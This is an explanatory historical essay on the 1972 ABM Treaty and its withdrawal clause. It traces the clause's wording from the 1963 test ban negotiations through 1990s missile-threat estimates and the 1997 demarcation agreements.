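# The 2002 US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and third-party threats as grounds for leaving an agreement

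## What the ABM Treaty forbade and how a party could leave

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave Russia six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement in which Washington and Moscow each promised not to build a nationwide defence against long-range nuclear missiles. It cited a danger from terrorists and smaller states, not from Russia. Whether a danger from outsiders can justify ending a bargain between two rivals depends largely on what the bargain was for and what the two governments had written about ending it.

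A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then falls to its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, can fly more than 5,500 kilometres. The missile carries one or more warheads, which separate from it and fall on their own. An interceptor is a missile designed to destroy another missile or its warhead before it lands. Launchers fire the interceptors, and radars find the target and guide the interceptors to it. Together, the interceptors, launchers and radars make up what the treaty calls an ABM system.

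### Why two rivals agreed to stay exposed

The argument against missile defense starts from retaliation. In the 1960s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could prevent a nuclear attack by the other, so each relied on being able to retaliate. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) called this ability "assured destruction", meaning the power to do an aggressor unacceptable damage even after absorbing a surprise attack. He put the number of American weapons on alert at more than 2,200, and estimated that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

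He contrasted this with a "first-strike capability", by which he meant the power to eliminate the other side's means of retaliation, not simply the power to shoot first. If each country can retaliate with unacceptable harm and neither can prevent the other from doing so, neither gains anything by starting a war. Strategists call this condition mutual vulnerability.

A nationwide shield threatens that condition because it stops some of the retaliation. McNamara expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles. *18 September 1967*, a University of Toronto archive page on the same speech, quotes his name for this process, the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". The attacker has the easier task in such a race because it can defeat any such shield by sending more warheads, or more dummy warheads, than the defender has interceptors, as McNamara pointed out in remarks reported in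 the newspaper article *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*. Another press report, *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved*, says he called it futile for each side to spend "$4 billion, $40 billion or $400 billion" and finish at the same balance.

This was a forecast of how the Soviet Union would behave, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when McNamara argued for limits at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviet Union was already putting interceptors around Moscow. Five years later both governments signed a treaty whose preamble adopted the American argument that limits on missile defence would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) also credits the treaty with helping to make later cuts in the two arsenals possible.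 The organisation favours arms control, however, and the end of the Cold War would explain a good part of those cuts even without the treaty.

### What 100 interceptors can do

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a country has 100 interceptors, enough to cover its whole territory, and faces three possible attacks. In the first, a major power fires all of its 3,000 warheads. In the second, the country with the interceptors has struck first and destroyed 98% of those warheads on the ground, leaving the major power only 60 to fire back. In the third, a small state fires five missiles with one warhead each.

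| Attack | Warheads fired | Warheads that land if every interceptor works | Warheads that land if each interceptor has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major power, full force | 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,950 |
| Major power, after losing 98% of its force | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Small state | 5 | 0 | almost certainly 0 |

The last column assumes that the defender spreads its interceptors as evenly as possible. Against 60 warheads, it can aim two interceptors at each of 40 and one at each of the other 20. A quarter of the 40 and half of the 20 get through, for a total of 20. Against five warheads, it can aim 20 interceptors at each, and the chance that any get through is about 1 in 200,000.

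The same 100 interceptors would therefore have little effect in a full exchange, a serious effect after a first strike and a decisive one against the small state. An official in the country that owns them can honestly say that they pose no threat to a rival with 3,000 warheads and that they protect the population from a newcomer with five. But the rival's planners have to consider the 60 warheads they would have left after a first strike. McNamara held that planners must assume the worst plausible case, which for the rival is a surprise attack followed by a shield that intercepts the surviving warheads.

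The rival can respond by building more warheads. To land 60 again, it would need 110 to survive the first strike, because the interceptors would destroy 50. If only 2% of its force survives, it needs 5,500 warheads, an increase of 2,500 in answer to 100 interceptors. The 2% survival rate is deliberately low. Real arsenals were better protected, and the more warheads survive, the less the shield matters. McNamara's 1967 figures included 656 missile launchers on submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any given time. Hiding missiles better would also cost less than building thousands more. But a power that doubted its warheads would survive would also have a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it lost them, and the preamble's reference to the risk of war concerns this danger.

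The small-state result is also fragile, but for a different reason. It assumes that interceptors fail independently of one another. If each of the five missiles also released 20 decoys that the defender could not tell from the warhead, the 100 interceptors would face 105 objects. If each interceptor targeted a different object with the same 50% chance of success, between two and three of the five warheads would land on average.

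### The prohibitions

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force on 3 October that year. In Article I, each country agreed "not to deploy ABM systems for a defense of the territory of its country", nor to provide a base for such a defence. Each thereby left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through, according to the official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

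Article I sets no threshold of size, and Article II defines an ABM system by reference to "strategic ballistic missiles" without regard to who fires them. The treaty therefore banned a limited defense against a small state as well as a large one against Moscow, whichever adversary a party said it had in mind. In terms of the arithmetic above, the treaty ruled out the third result to rule out the second.

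Article III then made two exceptions. Each country could defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each site, all within a radius of 150 kilometres. A separate agreed statement required the centres of the two areas to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could not merge into a regional shield. The silo exception fits the logic of retaliation well, since it helps missiles survive a first strike and leaves the cities open. The capital exception fits less well, but it accommodated the defences that already existed around Moscow, and 100 interceptors could do little there against the thousands of weapons that McNamara had counted.

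Before the Senate took up the treaty, the U.S. Department of State (1972) explained to Nixon that the Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow. The United States could finish the one it was building near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, but it had to give up a second silo defence, already under construction near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Neither country had begun work on its other permitted site, and a protocol of 3 July 1974 limited each to one area at a time, with the same cap of 100 interceptors (United Nations, 1977). Each could switch once to the other kind of area, after giving notice in one of the treaty's review years. The protocol took effect on 24 May 1976.

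Under Article V, neither country could "develop, test, or deploy" systems that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based", which left only fixed installations on land. A ship or satellite carrying interceptors does not stay inside a 150-kilometre circle, and a fleet of them could cover a continent. The ban on development and testing matters as much as the list of systems, because it meant a government could not lawfully try out a sea-based defence to learn whether it would work. Article V also barred launchers that fired more than one interceptor at a time and systems for reloading launchers rapidly, either of which would have undermined the cap on launchers.

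Other provisions guarded against evasion:

- Neither country could upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to counter strategic missiles, or test them in that role (Article VI).
- New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the national territory and face outward, where they would be of little use in guiding interceptors over the interior (Article VI).
- Neither could transfer ABM systems to other states or deploy them abroad (Article IX).
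- Each would check on the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and neither could interfere with these or deliberately hide things from them (Article XII).

The negotiators also planned for weapons that did not yet exist. In a statement they initialled on the day of signature, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), they agreed that if either side created defences "based on other physical principles", the two would discuss specific limits on them and add these to the treaty by amendment. The State Department read this as barring both sides from deploying such a system until the treaty was amended.

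### Changing the treaty, and leaving it

A government that found these terms too tight had two lawful ways out. Under Article XIV, either party could propose an amendment, and the two had to review the treaty every five years. At their first review, in the autumn of 1977, they agreed that it had worked well and needed no change. Between reviews they could use the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body set up under Article XIII to deal with matters including compliance and changes in the strategic situation that bore on the treaty. A new missile in the hands of a third country would be such a change. But both parties had to agree to an amendment and ratify it, so either could indefinitely block the other's request for a limited defence against third countries.

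A party could withdraw without anyone's consent. Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets each party withdraw, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized its supreme interests". The party must give the other six months' notice, including a statement of the events it "regards as having jeopardized" those interests. The State Department told Nixon that clauses of this type had become standard in arms control treaties since the war.

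Article XV allows a party to withdraw only if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its vital interests, so a quarrel over trade would not qualify. The government that wants to leave judges whether these conditions are met. The article's wording is "if it decides", and the government's statement need only list the events it "regards" as having done the damage. The article provides for no court or arbitrator and gives the other party no right to object. The other party does receive a written reason, which it can dispute in public, and six months' warning. Since a nationwide defence takes far longer than that to build, the other party has time to begin adjusting its forces before any shield exists.

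Article XV also does not specify whose conduct must produce the extraordinary events. On 9 May 1972, before the treaty was signed, Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, stated that if the United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years, US supreme interests could be in jeopardy, and that this would be a basis for withdrawal. The statement was unilateral, so it bound nobody and did not narrow the clause. A stalled negotiation with the other party or a new missile in a country that had never signed the treaty could meet the test in Article XV, if the departing government was willing to call the event extraordinary and put its reasons in writing.

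## 1963 to 1972: outside threats and the wording of the exit clause

The phrase "extraordinary events" in Article XV came from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union wrote that treaty and spent a week arguing about how a party could leave it. Much of the argument concerned China and France, which were not part of the talks. China was working on a bomb, and France already had one and was still testing.

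*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes China's nuclear ambitions as a central consideration in President John F. Kennedy's pursuit of a test ban. Kennedy and his advisers hoped that a treaty would isolate China, and they considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if China kept pursuing nuclear weapons anyway.

Since 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing by informal declarations. Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, recounted this history in a Senate floor debate filed as the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). France began testing in 1960, and the Soviet government warned that further French tests might lead it to resume its own. France tested again, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The Soviet Union had thus already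 pointed to a third country's actions before dropping a restraint it shared with its rival. It is doubtful how much the French tests influenced the decision. Fulbright said the Soviet tests followed long preparations, and Burr and Montford point to pressure from the Soviet military and a crisis over Berlin.

### Moscow, July 1963

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev opened the talks on 15 July, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko then spoke for the Soviet Union. W. Averell Harriman led the American delegation and Lord Hailsham the British one. The American delegation's cables home record the Soviet arguments only as the Americans heard them.

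Gromyko wanted no withdrawal article. On 16 July he argued that it would weaken the treaty in the eyes of the public. But he also said that if France kept testing, his government would have to examine the situation. Hailsham agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce on entering a marriage, but thought that parties who already had such circumstances in mind should write them down, or one of them might leave without warning.

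The Americans were worried about China. In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman reported telling Gromyko that Washington would feel differently about the clause if Moscow could assure it that China would join within a reasonable time or would not become a danger. Gromyko could give no such assurance. Harriman then asked for wording broad enough to cover every American reservation, "particularly testing by China", without naming any country.

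The next day he handed over a new draft and proposed calling it a "duration clause" because the word "withdrawal" seemed to offend the Soviet side. Harriman and Adrian Fisher, a member of the treaty's drafting committee, sent Washington the text in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. A party could reconsider its position if it determined that another party had broken the treaty or that "any other state" had done what the treaty forbade its parties to do. It would first have to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice, and the notice would count only if it came between 60 and 120 days after the event.

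Under this draft, a Chinese explosion in the atmosphere would release the United States, and a French one would release the Soviet Union. The time limit would stop a government from using an old test as a pretext for withdrawing. According to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, Hailsham liked the draft because it limited the right to withdraw, and he said that the Soviet reservation about France and the American one about China could not stay secret. Gromyko thought the substance had not changed. Harriman also told Gromyko that if he accepted a withdrawal article, the United States would probably drop the article allowing nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as engineering projects.

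On 18 July Gromyko responded with his own withdrawal clause. It did not mention violators and treated withdrawal as an exercise of every state's sovereignty. The State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18* shows that Harriman found it very interesting at first sight.

US officials objected to the Soviet text. At a meeting with Kennedy that day, summarised in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, Under Secretary of State George Ball doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty that a party could denounce for reasons unconnected with testing. He added that the Soviet Union had justified its return to testing in 1961 in much the same terms. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that the Soviet text would make the whole arrangement "totally illusory", because any party could cancel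 it on 90 days' notice for any reason.

Rusk's cable also explained the legal reasoning behind the American position. A state always has the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests are in danger, but it has a right to do so only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. An exit clause therefore makes lawful some withdrawals that would otherwise be breaches, and its wording determines which ones.

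The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records another meeting between the two sides that day. Harriman objected that "extraordinary circumstances", the phrase in the Soviet draft, might mean almost anything. He wanted to replace it with a statement that a nuclear explosion had occurred in one of the prohibited environments, and he hinted that the talks might break down over the point. Gromyko replied that this amounted to singling out some unnamed state as a future violator. He said that any state that felt compelled to leave would be free to do so and to explain why, and that nobody could restrict that right.

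Harriman answered that he was accusing nobody in the room, since "anyone outside the three" could carry out the explosion. He did not expect any of the three to do so. Hailsham asked whether Gromyko would object to any link with a nuclear event, even in language that implied no violation. Gromyko replied, "Yes, indeed!" But in summing up, he said that broader language would cover explosions anyway, and that "all of us would understand that this is what is referred to".

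Both sides therefore assumed that a test by an outsider would be grounds for leaving. They disagreed about whether the clause should allow any other grounds.

Gromyko made a partial concession the following day. Harriman had offered to drop all mention of violation if the text could still refer to a nuclear explosion. According to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*, Gromyko proposed instead that the circumstances for withdrawal be "related to the contents of the treaty", which Hailsham called a substantial improvement. In Washington on 21 July, CIA director John McCone told senior colleagues that a clause tied to the treaty's content was acceptable, according to his note in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

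In the last step, on 22 July, Harriman suggested leaving the Russian text as it stood and changing only the English, so that "contents" became "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" became "extraordinary events". Gromyko agreed, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. The change from "circumstances" to "events" seems to narrow the clause, but only the English changed, and the treaty makes the two languages equally authentic. Gromyko had made the real concession two days earlier, when he offered the link to the treaty's contents.

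France and China stayed on the agenda until the end of the talks. At the same meeting Gromyko reserved his government's right to issue a formal statement about France. On 23 July Washington instructed Harriman to warn that any such statement would oblige the United States to make a similar one about Communist China, which was "known to be endeavoring to acquire an atomic capability". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* quotes the instruction. The three delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July.

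### From Article IV to Article XV

The initialled text appears in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). Its withdrawal article compares as follows with the American draft of 17 July and Article XV of the ABM Treaty.

| | US draft, July 1963 | Test ban, Article IV | ABM Treaty, Article XV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for leaving | A party breaks the treaty, or "any other state" does what it forbids | "Extraordinary events" related to the subject matter | The same |
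| Harm required | None stated | Supreme interests in jeopardy | The same |
| Who judges | The departing party | The departing party | The departing party |
| Consultation first | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Notice | At least 60 days, within a fixed period after the event | Three months | Six months |
| Statement of the events | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Who may belong | All states, it was hoped | All states | The United States and the Soviet Union |

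In 1972 the two governments doubled the notice period and required a withdrawing party to state the events behind its decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, already had that requirement. Neither treaty included the parts of the American draft that would have tied withdrawal to a particular, recent act.

That mattered more in 1972 than it had in 1963. A country outside the test ban that explodes a bomb in the atmosphere does exactly what the parties have promised not to do, but a country outside the ABM Treaty could build a long-range missile without doing anything the treaty barred its own parties from doing, because the treaty restricted defences and not offensive weapons.

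If the United States had won its wording of 19 July 1963 and the negotiators of 1972 had carried the same idea into the ABM Treaty, a party could have withdrawn when someone deployed a forbidden missile defence, but not because a small state had a new ICBM. The adopted wording allowed a government to argue that such a missile was "related to the subject matter" of the treaty, because ABM systems exist to stop such missiles. The United States relied on this latitude in 2001, and had it largely because of Gromyko, despite objections from Ball and Rusk.

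### What the Senate heard, and what China did

Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate on 8 August. *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963) lists the right to withdraw on three months' notice among the points in the treaty's favour. Elsewhere he promised to stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere "if the actions of others so require", but he did not name China or France. He also told senators that the treaty was the whole agreement and that his negotiators had reached no other understanding, so Gromyko's remark about what everyone would understand had no formal standing.

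Kennedy argued in the message that no gains another power could make by testing would offset the American ability to deter or survive a nuclear attack. This weakened the case for an early exit, because if he was right, a first Chinese test would be an extraordinary event but would hardly jeopardize supreme interests. Some senators hoped the question would never arise. Senator John Pastore told McCone in July that the treaty might give the Chinese a "moral inhibition" against testing. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963.

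China exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, in October 1964. Burr and Montford observe that both China and France went on testing there for years. Harriman and Gromyko had such tests in mind when they wrote the clause, yet none of the three original parties withdrew. For the United States and the Soviet Union, an outsider's action could be the kind of event the clause describes without creating the danger to supreme interests that it also requires.

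### Sentinel and Safeguard

In a speech on 18 September 1967, McNamara announced a light US missile defence against China and explained why a shield against the Soviet Union would fail. He expected China to have its first ICBMs in the early 1970s. He said a Chinese attack would be suicidal because the United States could destroy China in return. But he could imagine the Chinese government miscalculating, and he saw marginal grounds for considering a light defence prudent. The system was named Sentinel, and the press put its cost at $5 billion.

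McNamara made an early case for a limited defence, but he warned in the same speech that pressure would build to expand the light system into a heavy one aimed at the Soviet Union. If an American defence secretary expected that pressure, Soviet planners had good reason to expect it too.

China may not have been the only reason for the system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and many members of Congress had been pressing for a defence against Soviet missiles, and a system against China was the smallest the administration could offer them. McNamara himself called the grounds for deploying it marginal, which fits this reading.

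President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969, after residents near several planned sites had protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes. Safeguard's main purpose was to protect American missile silos against a Soviet attack. Its second purpose, kept from Sentinel, was to defend the population against the kind of attack that China might be able to mount within the decade, and its third was to defend against accidental launches. The first two Safeguard sites were the silo defences near Grand Forks and Malmstrom.

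### The talks of 1969 to 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, eight months after Nixon's announcement. By the summer of 1970 the American delegation had offered to limit missile defence to the two capitals or to ban it altogether, and either outcome would have ended the plan to protect the whole country against China. That year Congress also funded more work on defending silos but refused money for the sites meant to protect the population.

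The Soviet side raised the danger of attack by a third country, but not as a reason for a national missile defense. In July 1970 its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, privately suggested to Gerard Smith that the two governments agree to act together against any other nuclear power that launched, or was preparing, a "provocative" attack. The obvious candidate was China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on their common border the year before. The Nixon administration refused because it was seeking an opening to Beijing and its European allies would have distrusted such a pact. In September 1971 the two governments reached a more modest agreement, promising to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

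Third countries came up again in the last days of the talks, over offensive weapons. An interim agreement signed alongside the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers on each side. On 17 May 1972 Semenov declared that if America's NATO allies enlarged their missile submarine fleets beyond current plans, the Soviet Union would have the right to add submarines of its own. He was claiming that weapons held by states outside the agreement could change Soviet obligations under it. Smith replied a week later that the United States did not accept the validity of Semenov's reasoning. Both declarations were published with the agreements as unilateral statements. The case differed somewhat from China's, because Britain and France were US allies and their submarines added to the force facing the Soviet Union.

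The treaty could have allowed a thin national defence, which the United States could readily have justified by pointing to China. The main obstacle was that any nationwide system, however few its interceptors, needs large radars that cover the whole country. These take years to build, while interceptors can be added much faster. A country with a thin defence could therefore expand it quickly, and a cap on interceptors alone would leave its rival with little warning of a breakout. For this reason, Article I forbids a base for a national defence as well as the defence itself. The political need for a defence against China had also faded. Nixon had visited Beijing in February 1972, three months before he signed the treaty in Moscow, and China still had no missile that could reach the continental United States.

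Smith's statement of 9 May 1972 fits this record. It tied a possible American withdrawal to the talks on offensive weapons, out of concern that Soviet missiles might come to threaten the American retaliatory force. He did not mention China or any other third party, although his government had cited China to justify Safeguard three years earlier. The five years he had allowed for a fuller agreement ended in 1977 with none in force, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

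## 1991 to 2000: North Korea, Iran and the attempt to amend the treaty

Missile defence returned to American politics in the 1980s, still directed against the Soviet Union. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop weapons, some of them in space, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In 1985 his administration adopted a reading of the ABM Treaty that allowed it to test such weapons. According to *Is that Legal?* (Penney, 2002), no earlier administration had read the treaty that way.

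On 29 January 1991, with the Cold War ending, President George H. W. Bush narrowed the programme's aim, telling Congress that it would now seek protection from limited missile strikes, "whatever their source". The resulting plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, called for about 1,000 small interceptors in orbit and about 750 on the ground. Its planners wanted to stop up to 200 warheads, about the load of one large Soviet submarine, in case a commander fired without orders or the Soviet government lost control of its arsenal.

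In 1991 no small state could have launched even one warhead at the United States, let alone 200. But the Gulf War, which was under way when Bush spoke, brought small states into the argument. Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot missiles had limited success in stopping them. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* traces part of the new interest in missile defence to those attacks.

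Bush's plan would have violated the treaty by covering the whole country, putting interceptors in space and deploying many times the 100 interceptors it allowed. He could withdraw under Article XV or persuade Moscow to amend the treaty, which looked possible for a few months in 1992.

### The idea of a joint defence

Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, proposed a joint global defence on 31 January 1992. At a summit in Washington on 17 June, he and Bush agreed to pursue one, and three teams of Russian and American experts began studying it. A joint system was attractive because, if both governments controlled it, neither could use it to block the other's retaliation.

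The Russian government wanted to keep the ABM Treaty and also run a missile defence system jointly with the United States. Savelyev's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (1992), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, described how it tried to do both. Grigory Berdennikov, a senior foreign ministry official, argued that the treaty restricted only national defences and so did not cover a jointly run system. Savelyev thought this argument dishonest. The treaty bans ABM systems beyond the permitted site whoever runs them, and Article IX bars either country from transferring them to another state.

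He thought Moscow might agree to amendments, perhaps allowing four or five sites, or 400 to 500 interceptors at each, in return for a ban on weapons in space. But he rejected that bargain too, because an amendment permitting national defences would contradict the treaty's first article. He wanted both governments to replace the treaty with something looser.

Some Russian officials held views close to his. On 20 July 1992 a group of senior defence officials visiting Washington endorsed a resolution that the treaty should not hamper defences against "the global threat of limited strikes". President Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, let the talks lapse before it was clear which side of the Russian government would win. He also dropped the plan for interceptors in space and put most of the money into defences against shorter-range missiles.

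### When could a new country strike?

After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, many of them pressed for a national missile defence without delay. Clinton's officials answered that no new country yet had a missile to defend against, so the two sides argued over forecasts of future threats.

The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), a joint US intelligence estimate released with redactions in 2024, concluded that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada before 2010. The analysts studied the motives, economies and technology of 18 countries. They judged that North Korea had the most advanced programme among hostile developing countries. Its Taepodong-2, then in development, would have a range of 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres, enough to reach parts of Alaska and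 the outlying western islands of Hawaii. Analysts' estimates of the earliest date it could be operational ranged from 2000 to 2005. A longer-range missile would probably come after 2010, though a faster programme than they expected might produce one by then. Iran would need a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres and could not build one in under 15 years. Foreign help was a "wild card" that could shorten any of these times.

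Republicans in Congress attacked the estimate, and two reviews followed in December 1996. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the analysts had stated their main judgment with complete certainty, which their own caveats and the gaps in intelligence did not support. A panel under Robert Gates, who had run the CIA under George H. W. Bush, thought the conclusion was sound and the case for it stronger than the one the analysts had made. The two findings are compatible, since analysts can be overconfident in a correct forecast.

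Congress had meanwhile set up its own commission, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defence. Republican leaders had nominated six of its nine members. On 15 July 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission (1998) reported unanimously that North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. It added that American intelligence might not know of the decision for several of those years. The commission's unanimity carries some weight because its members disagreed about missile defence, and one of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, had long criticised national systems.

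The commissioners reached this result by asking what a determined government still had to do before a first flight, and what it could buy, borrow or steal to get there. Intelligence analysts usually started from what a programme had demonstrated and estimated how long the rest would take. The commissioners accepted that their method meant extrapolating "beyond what the hard evidence at hand unequivocally supports", but said that analysts who relied on firm evidence had lagged behind real programmes by two to eight years. North Korea, for example, had deployed its medium-range No Dong missile after what seems to have been a single successful test, where American and Soviet practice would have led analysts to expect a series. The commissioners also refused to call foreign help a "wild card", because they considered it a fact.

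In 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission judged the North Korean missile threat to be more serious than the 1995 analysts had. It concluded that lighter versions of the Taepodong-2 might fly 10,000 kilometres and reach an arc of the western United States from Phoenix, Arizona, to Madison, Wisconsin. Once the missile was ready, North Korea could test it within six months of deciding to do so. The commission also concluded that Iran had the technical ability to demonstrate a similar missile within five years of a decision.

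The five years begin only once a decision is made, and outsiders may not detect that decision. Spurgeon Keeny, who headed the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms control treaties, pointed out that if the decision might already lie several years in the past, the threat might appear at any moment. The forecast is also very hard to refute, because a year without a missile could always mean that the decision had not yet been made. Years later, in the Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, a critic judged the report "spectacularly wrong" about its main premise.

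### The Taepodong-1 and the 1999 estimate

The commission seemed vindicated within seven weeks. On 31 August 1998 North Korea launched a Taepodong-1 over Japan in a failed attempt to put a small satellite into orbit. The rocket had a third stage that American intelligence had not known about, and a three-stage rocket of this kind could in principle carry a light load more than 5,500 kilometres.

In September 1999 the U.S. intelligence community published a new assessment, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*. In it, analysts acknowledged that in 1994 they had expected both Taepodong missiles to fly years earlier than they did. They had been roughly right about when North Korea would show a rocket of intercontinental range, but had expected it to be the larger Taepodong-2. The Taepodong-1 had also shown less than the headlines suggested, because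 North Korea had not tested a payload that could survive re-entry and a converted Taepodong-1 probably could not carry anything as heavy as an early nuclear weapon.

The new forecast was that by 2015 the United States would most likely face ICBMs from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq, in addition to those of Russia and China. The analysts disagreed about Iran. They expected North Korea to test the Taepodong-2 in 1999 unless it held back for political reasons. A two-stage version could carry a payload of several hundred kilograms, enough for an early nuclear weapon, to Alaska and Hawaii. A three-stage version could carry the same payload anywhere in the United States.

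| Date of forecast | North Korea | Iran | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | Taepodong-2 operational in 2000 to 2005 at the earliest, reaching parts of Alaska and outlying Hawaiian islands; longer-range ICBM unlikely by 2010 | No ICBM in under 15 years | An operational missile that can reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada |
| July 1998 | Able to inflict major destruction within about five years of a decision; Taepodong-2 test possible within six months of an order | Able to demonstrate an ICBM within five years of a decision | A missile that can reach any of the 50 states, counted from its first flight |
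| September 1999 | Taepodong-2 test expected that year unless politics delayed it | Could test an ICBM within a few years; views on a test ranged from likely before 2010 to less than an even chance by 2015 | A missile that can reach any of the 50 states, counted from its first successful flight test |

Much of the change between the first and last rows comes from the final column. Cirincione (2000), in *Assessing the Ballistic Missile Threat*, told a Senate committee that three changes of method accounted for almost all of it. Analysts had begun to count Alaska and Hawaii, which brought the nearest American territory some 5,000 kilometres closer. They dated the threat from a missile's first test instead of its deployment about five years later. They also emphasised what a country could do rather than what it was likely to do. Cirincione, who worked on proliferation at the Carnegie Endowment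 for International Peace, was sceptical of national missile defence, but the documents support his account of the Taepodong-2. In 1995 some analysts already thought that it might fly in 1996 and be operational by 2000, but it did not count as a threat to the United States because it could not reach the 48 contiguous states.

The change of method was partly defensible. Alaska and Hawaii are states, and a government that wanted only to frighten Washington might be content with one lightly tested missile. Cirincione's counterexample was India, which had first tested its Agni missile years earlier and still had not put it into production. The shift from "likely" to "could" is harder to justify as a basis for policy. Some intelligence analysts objected to it in the 1999 document itself because they thought it gave too much credence to developments that might prove implausible. The Los Angeles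 Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. 'Serious,' Report Warns* described the shift as a first for the agencies and a move in Rumsfeld's direction.

The difference mattered a great deal for the treaty because a list of what hostile states could do within 15 years will nearly always include something that seems to meet the supreme-interests test in Article XV, whereas an estimate of what they will probably do may not.

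The 1999 analysts also wrote that North Korea, Iran and Iraq would see such missiles mainly as tools of deterrence and coercion, since using them would invite devastating retaliation. The worry was that a government with a few missiles could make Washington hesitate in a regional war. A state that wanted to deliver a weapon without being blamed had cheaper and more reliable options, such as a ship or a truck, which no missile defence would stop. The case for a limited defence therefore rested largely on preserving American freedom of action abroad, though protection against an irrational or desperate leader was a further reason.

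### The 1997 agreements

The Gulf War had also created a demand for better defences against shorter-range missiles, which Americans called theatre missile defences. The ABM Treaty did not limit these directly, but Article VI barred either country from giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles, and nobody had defined the line between theatre and strategic defences. Clinton's officials wanted to build advanced theatre defences that might have some theoretical capability against an ICBM. The Russians feared that the United States would use them against Russia's deterrent.

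Negotiations began in late 1993. Clinton and Yeltsin settled the main terms for the faster systems in a March 1997 statement, reproduced in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). Their representatives signed the agreements in New York on 26 September that year.

The dividing line was based on speed. For interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second, the Standing Consultative Commission (1997) accepted that a system complied with the treaty if its owner tested it only against targets that flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same target limits to faster interceptors and banned any based in space. Each government still had to judge for itself whether a faster system that met these limits was legal.

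A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is moving when its engines stop. It needs roughly 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres and about 7 to travel 10,000. Hitting slower targets therefore does not prove that a defence can hit an ICBM. An interceptor's speed determines how far it can get in the few minutes available, and doubling that speed roughly quadruples the area that one site can defend.

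The two governments also agreed not to deploy theatre defences for use against each other, and to keep the number and location of such defences consistent with the shorter-range missile programmes "confronting that Party". In effect, this tied each side's theatre defences to the missile threat from third parties. The 1972 text had no such provision.

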